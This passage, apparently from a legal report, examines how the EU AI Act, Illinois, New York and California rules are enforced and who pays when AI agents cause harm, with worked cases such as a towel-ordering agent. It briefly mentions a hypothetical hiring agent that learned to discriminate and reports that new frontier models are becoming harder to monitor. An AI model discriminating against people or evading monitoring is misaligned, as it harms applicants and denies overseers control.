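For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a first penalty of $1 million is 0.05% of a year's sales, compared with 3% under the EU's rules. A state could allege several violations at once, but the bad publicity might still harm the company more than the penalty.

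The main penalty clause in the Illinois act applies only to large developers. The start-up in the earlier example, a smaller frontier developer with $30 million in revenue, could fail to report an incident without facing a penalty under that clause. The act leaves other laws in place, so the state might have to rely on a general statute instead.

Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer will have to file its disclosure statement before it works on a frontier model in the state. But the state cannot reject the statement on the ground that the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to any other liability.

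The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. A state can still ask a court to restrain a developer under general statutes, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

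The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency and internal controls, and explains any material deviations. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Such an audit could catch a company that promised to test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test. It would be less useful if the company promised a weak test and ran it, because the auditor checks compliance and does not certify that a model is safe.

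### Model weights that people have already downloaded

Recall works poorly once a company has published a model's weights. The provider can delete its own copy and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The Act's definition of recall covers measures "aiming" to end a system's use, and there is no separate definition for models. A provider could therefore argue that it had complied by making a serious effort, even if thousands of people were still running the model.

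The amendments partly take this into account. Their explanatory text on the ban on non-consensual intimate images says corrective measures should be reasonable for the particular system, and mentions open-source releases as a factor.

Authorities could still act against a company that sells a product built on the withdrawn model, because that company is the provider of its own system. They could do much less about private users. The best time to prevent harm from open weights is before release. The Commission has some chance to do so because providers must notify it when a model passes the compute threshold, but it would need to examine the model quickly enough to intervene.

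### Companies that are abroad or no longer exist

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. But a fine could be hard to collect from a company with no office or bank account in the EU, because the company might refuse to pay and courts elsewhere often decline to collect another government's penalties. Officials also couldn't search the company's premises, since their power of entry covers only property in the EU. Most foreign providers of models must appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact, but this may not give officials any assets to seize.

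Restricting sales is a stronger threat if the foreign company wants European customers. It means little to one that gives its model away.

If the software firm went bankrupt after selling its hiring tool to 300 employers, a fine would be one more claim on whatever money was left. An order concerning the system could still work, because deployers are operators too. An authority could require the supermarket to stop using the tool, although nobody would be left to repair it.

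A company might also leave the liability with a subsidiary that has no money. The AI Act bases fines for an "undertaking" on its total worldwide turnover, and in competition law a parent and its subsidiary can form a single undertaking. An authority might therefore try to make the parent pay, but the courts have not yet decided how far that reasoning applies to the Act.

For systems it supervises, the AI Office also has a limited time to impose a fine, normally five years from an infringement or from the end of a continuing one. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would help with a slow investigation, but not if the company had disappeared in the meantime.

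### Evidence that only the company has

To show that a system broke a technical standard, an authority needs the version that was in use at the time. A hosted product may change every week, so the hiring tool that an inspector tests in June may not be the one that rejected an applicant in March. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data, but the order can't recover data deleted before it was issued. For high-risk systems, authorities can also demand documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient.

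A company can decline a "simple" request about a system under the AI Office's supervision, although any answer it gives must be correct. A request by formal decision is binding. The Office also used the word "simple" in the title of its first requests to model providers, sent on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Even a full answer may be hard to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They say the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. The criticism is fair, because an official who can't measure a model's training compute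 must largely trust the company's figure.

The amendments require the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leave the amount to the normal budget process. The Office can appoint outside experts and has opened channels for complaints from the public, people who work with AI providers, and companies that build on others' models. An insider may know which test a company left out of its report, and a company that builds on a model may notice a fault before the Office does.

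Illinois relies more on the auditor. Its act gives state officials no power to test a model themselves, and the report they receive may have passages blacked out to protect trade secrets or security. The state could seek more evidence through the court if the Attorney General sued, but it would first need a reason to sue.

### Good paperwork and an unsafe product

A laboratory could publish a framework, follow every step in it and report honestly on its tests, and criminals could still use its model to break into hospitals with a technique that the tests did not cover. Under the Illinois act, the laboratory might owe no penalty, because it followed its framework and reported what it had to.

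The Illinois penalty for companies that break their own frameworks can encourage them to promise less. A company risks a penalty if it promises to delay any model with serious hacking ability and then releases one, but it is almost impossible to prove that it broke a promise only to "consider" the risk. Public embarrassment limits this to some extent, as does the requirement that the framework describe how the company sets its thresholds and uses outside assessors.

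The EU can do more in this situation. Article 82 lets a national authority act against a high-risk system even if it complies with the Act, and Article 93 lets the Commission seek changes to a model whose evaluation has raised serious concern. However, both require someone to discover the danger without relying on the company's documents. Article 82 also doesn't cover ordinary systems, which include most coding agents and office assistants.

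### Proceedings since August 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have opened any formal proceedings under the AI Act between 2 August and 6 December 2026. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its information requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December or slip to January.

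Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are mostly about how the companies manage risk, although the incidents began with what their models did. National authorities do not appear to have announced any proceedings under the Act either.

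### How drafting affects enforcement

The table lists common ways to write a duty and, for each, the evidence a regulator would need, the main remedy and the easiest way for a company to avoid the duty. Many laws combine several of these approaches.

| Drafting choice | Evidence needed | Main remedy | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider must ensure that its system meets a standard, as in the EU's high-risk rules | Tests of the version customers use, with its documents and logs | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and a fine | Excluding high-risk uses on paper while customers continue them |
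| Nobody may supply or use a system for a banned practice | The provider's purpose and safeguards, and the user's conduct | Prohibition, and the EU's highest fines | Using downloaded weights in private |
| Training compute triggers duties for a model | Training records and evaluations of the model | In the EU, restriction, withdrawal or a fine; in the three states, a civil penalty | Distilling a larger model, or keeping each model below the threshold |
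| Revenue or research spending triggers duties for a company | Accounts and ownership records | A fine, or an order covering the whole company if the law allows one | Dividing the money between companies with hidden links |
| The company must follow its own safety framework | Internal documents, interviews with staff and an audit | A civil penalty | Writing a framework that promises little |
| The company must file a statement before it operates | The statement, and proof that it is true | A daily penalty | Paying the penalty as a business cost |

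## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate people harmed by an AI agent. Victims usually have to bring a private claim, and their chances depend heavily on the kind of loss. From 9 December 2026, EU law will make software manufacturers pay for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data without proof of carelessness. It won't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a mistaken order, so victims will still have to rely on contracts and older rules about fault for those. California has removed one possible defence, but claimants there still have to prove their case.

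### The defence that California removed

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the earlier example of the hotel chain's booking agent, this rule would apply to the model's developer, the travel company that built the agent and the hotel chain.

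The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, points out that an AI has no insurance or bank account to pay a victim. The letter compares the rule to the one for dog bites, where a negligent owner can't blame the dog. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further and declare that an AI system cannot bear any liability.

AB 316 keeps every other defence, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation (whether its conduct led to the harm), foreseeability (whether a reasonable company could have expected the harm) and the fault of other people or companies. The legislature added this clause late, after business groups objected. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would otherwise exclude any evidence about an AI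 system.

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, includes a hypothetical case in which XYZ Corp. sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company skips recommended safety checks and doesn't adequately test how the software responds to construction zones. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software misreads the data and accelerates, and the car severely injures a pedestrian.

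To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian has to prove four things:

- XYZ owed the public a duty to take reasonable care.
- XYZ breached that duty, in this case by skipping the tests.
- The breach caused the collision, and the harm was foreseeable.
- The pedestrian suffered losses, such as medical bills and missed wages.

XYZ can argue that the car's manufacturer shares the blame because it fitted no manual override, which could reduce what XYZ pays, but not that the software decided to accelerate by itself.

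The pedestrian's case is strong because XYZ cut corners. If XYZ had tested construction zones as thoroughly as any careful company would, and the software had accelerated anyway, the pedestrian might fail to prove a breach, even though the injury was the same. AB 316 would not help the pedestrian, because XYZ would argue that it had taken care, not that the software had acted on its own.

The banned argument is also hard to separate from the permitted ones. The Assembly's analysis describes the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the enacted text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. A court should follow the text, so a company whose agent does something strange may be unable to argue that the agent acted on its own, but able to use the same logs to argue that nobody could have expected it to act that way.

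AB 316 probably changes the outcome of few cases. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no sign that anyone had used the autonomy defence in California and thought it unlikely to succeed. The committee also rejected TechNet's claim that the bill would impose strict liability, and the law firm Baker Botts agrees that the final act does not. The act's main benefit is sparing victims years of litigation over the autonomy defence.

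An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of the job. The committee wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI would make the same claim, but left the question open. AB 316 would seem to block this argument if the owner is in effect blaming the AI's autonomy. But the claimant would first have to persuade a court to treat software like an employee, which the act doesn't require.

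### Air Canada's chatbot and later cases

Both committees cite a Canadian case. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral on a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including fees.

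The claim succeeded because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. In a passage quoted by the Assembly committee, the tribunal wrote that Air Canada had "in effect" suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity by denying responsibility for what it told customers. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as simply part of the airline's website. Many accounts report that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, which goes further than the tribunal's wording.

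*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is useful because the passenger lost only money and recovered it. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. If it had bought the wrong ticket on its own, a court would also have had to decide whether the purchase was valid.

Two American cases have since tested other kinds of claim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the judge let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a larger group. The agent in this ruling is the company, not its software, and the court has not found that the software discriminated. The ruling could still help an applicant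 rejected by the supermarket's hiring tool, since it allows a claim against the firm that sold the tool as well as against the employer.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let his mother's product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. No court appears to have decided who pays when an AI agent makes a mistaken purchase.

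### When software is a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, which settles for Europe the question that the Florida judge could answer only in part. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The victim has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

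Suppose a hospital uses the medical software firm's tool from the earlier example, and one of the tool's summaries leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient nearly dies.

The software is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider, among other things, how people could foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after its release, and how other connected products might affect it. A warning in the manual that "summaries may contain errors" would not by itself make an unsafe product safe. The directive's explanatory text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

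This standard would have made the pedestrian's second case easier in Europe, because the pedestrian could cite the fact that the car accelerated into a closed road, no matter how carefully XYZ had tested its software.

The patient could claim from the software firm. If the fault lay in the underlying model, the patient could also claim from the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The patient could recover the full amount from either company, and the two would then divide the cost between themselves. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, the victim can ask a distributor, or in some cases an online marketplace, to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor or marketplace becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month.

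The hospital is not on this list. An organisation that uses a product is liable under the directive only if it also has another role, for example because it built the software itself or substantially modified it before putting it into service. If the hospital had told its doctors never to check the original notes, the patient would have to sue it under ordinary medical negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

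A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence isn't available if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that the manufacturer still controls. Most agents run on their provider's servers, so providers could rarely use it. The provider of the recruitment agent in the earlier example could not avoid liability merely because the agent learned to prefer local applicants after the sale. The rejected applicants would still have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover discrimination.

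Another defence, which could matter more for AI, frees a manufacturer from liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts may well apply it narrowly, because developers can usually discover a model's failures by testing it, even though researchers often can't explain them. Member states can also keep existing laws that exclude this defence.

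The directive also does not treat information as a product, which may make it difficult to apply to chatbots. Its explanatory text gives e-books and media files as examples. The software firm could argue that a bad summary is only bad information, but the better answer is probably that the program malfunctioned when it produced the summary. The firm's argument would be stronger for a general chatbot that gave a user poor medical advice.

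### Help with proof

The patient in this example has no access to the software firm's test results. Under the directive, if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the firm doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

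The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the patient establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.

If the firm discloses everything but the technology is so complex that the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving the case, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

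The presumption about safety rules lets claimants use breaches of the AI Act to support a claim that a product is defective. For example, a court can presume that a product is defective if it cannot record its operation as EU law requires. A victim could rely on such a breach even if no regulator had noticed it. Until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, claimants will mostly need to rely on other safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

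### Which losses count

Only human beings can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The table shows how the directive's rules on damage would apply to mistakes that an AI agent might make, assuming the agent was defective.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong pool chemical, which burns a hotel guest | Yes, as personal injury |
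| Overheats a private flat and starts a fire | Yes, as property damage |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, if the loss costs the family money |
| Deletes a hotel's booking records | No, because the data are professional |
| Ranks a job applicant lower because of age | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| Buys a private customer the wrong plane ticket | No, because the customer loses only money |

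The directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to a victim and national laws that cap it, but only for the losses the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these protections with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

### National laws that are not ready

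The directive as first published left a one-day gap. The 1985 law covered products released before 9 December 2026 and the directive covered those released after that date, so neither covered a product released on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May. An agent already on the market stays under the 1985 law until it is substantially modified, which can happen through an update or the system's own learning.

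A larger problem is that a victim generally cannot rely on a directive to sue a private company until the member state has written it into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and a victim may be able to sue a state that missed the deadline, but both routes are less certain than a claim under a clear statute.

Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. The Bundestag then passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas,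 2026) reported that it would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

National laws may also differ in ways that affect AI cases. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants benefit from the presumptions. The directive does not clearly allow this, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

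### Two proposals that are not law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Both businesses and individuals could have used these rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

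The withdrawal left fault-based claims to 27 sets of national rules. It matters most for people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as the applicant who suffers discrimination. But the proposal would have helped claimants prove fault only where national law already recognised the loss, and it would not have created any new right to compensation.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current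 session ends in early January 2027.

### An order for €50,000

The hotel chain's purchasing agent, which ordered 10,000 towels instead of 1,000, is a good test of these rules. Suppose the towels cost €5 each. The chain keeps the 1,000 it needed and sells the other 9,000, which cost €45,000, for €20,000, so it loses €25,000.

Suppose also that the chain is in Germany and pays a software firm €300 a month for the agent, which the firm built on another company's model. The firm's terms limit its liability to twelve months' fees, or €3,600.

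| Route | What the chain might recover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the order | Up to €25,000 | The linen supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| Contract claim against the software firm | €3,600 | The limit in the firm's terms |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | The chain is a company, and it lost only money |
| Negligence claim against the model's developer | Probably nothing | Courts are reluctant to award purely financial losses to someone with no contract |
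| Complaint under the AI Act | Nothing | Any fine goes to public funds, and buying towels is not a high-risk use |

The first route is the most valuable, but it is unlikely to work. Where a country has adopted UNCITRAL's attribution rule, the order would be treated as the chain's own. Ordinary contract law often leads to the same result. Some countries let a buyer cancel after certain kinds of mistake, but it is unclear whether a wrong decision by software would qualify, and a buyer who cancels may have to compensate the seller for its costs.

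The contract claim is more likely to succeed, though the chain still has to show that the firm broke a promise. A promise that the agent would follow quantity limits would help the chain much more than a promise to provide the service with reasonable care. German courts can strike out unfair terms even in contracts between businesses, so the limit on the firm's liability might not stand. If it does, the chain bears €21,400 of the loss unless its insurance covers mistakes by software.

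The chain's position could be worse in California. If the chain refused to pay for the towels and the supplier sued, the chain would be a defendant that had "used" AI. AB 316 applies to any civil action, whether over a personal injury or an unpaid bill, so the chain probably couldn't argue that the agent had placed the order autonomously.

The €3,600 limit also affects how carefully the software firm designs the agent. A check that paused any order ten times larger than usual would have prevented the loss. But if the firm never has to pay a customer more than €3,600, it has little financial reason to build the check unless customers ask for it. The chain has more to lose, and can require a manager's approval for any order above, say, €10,000.
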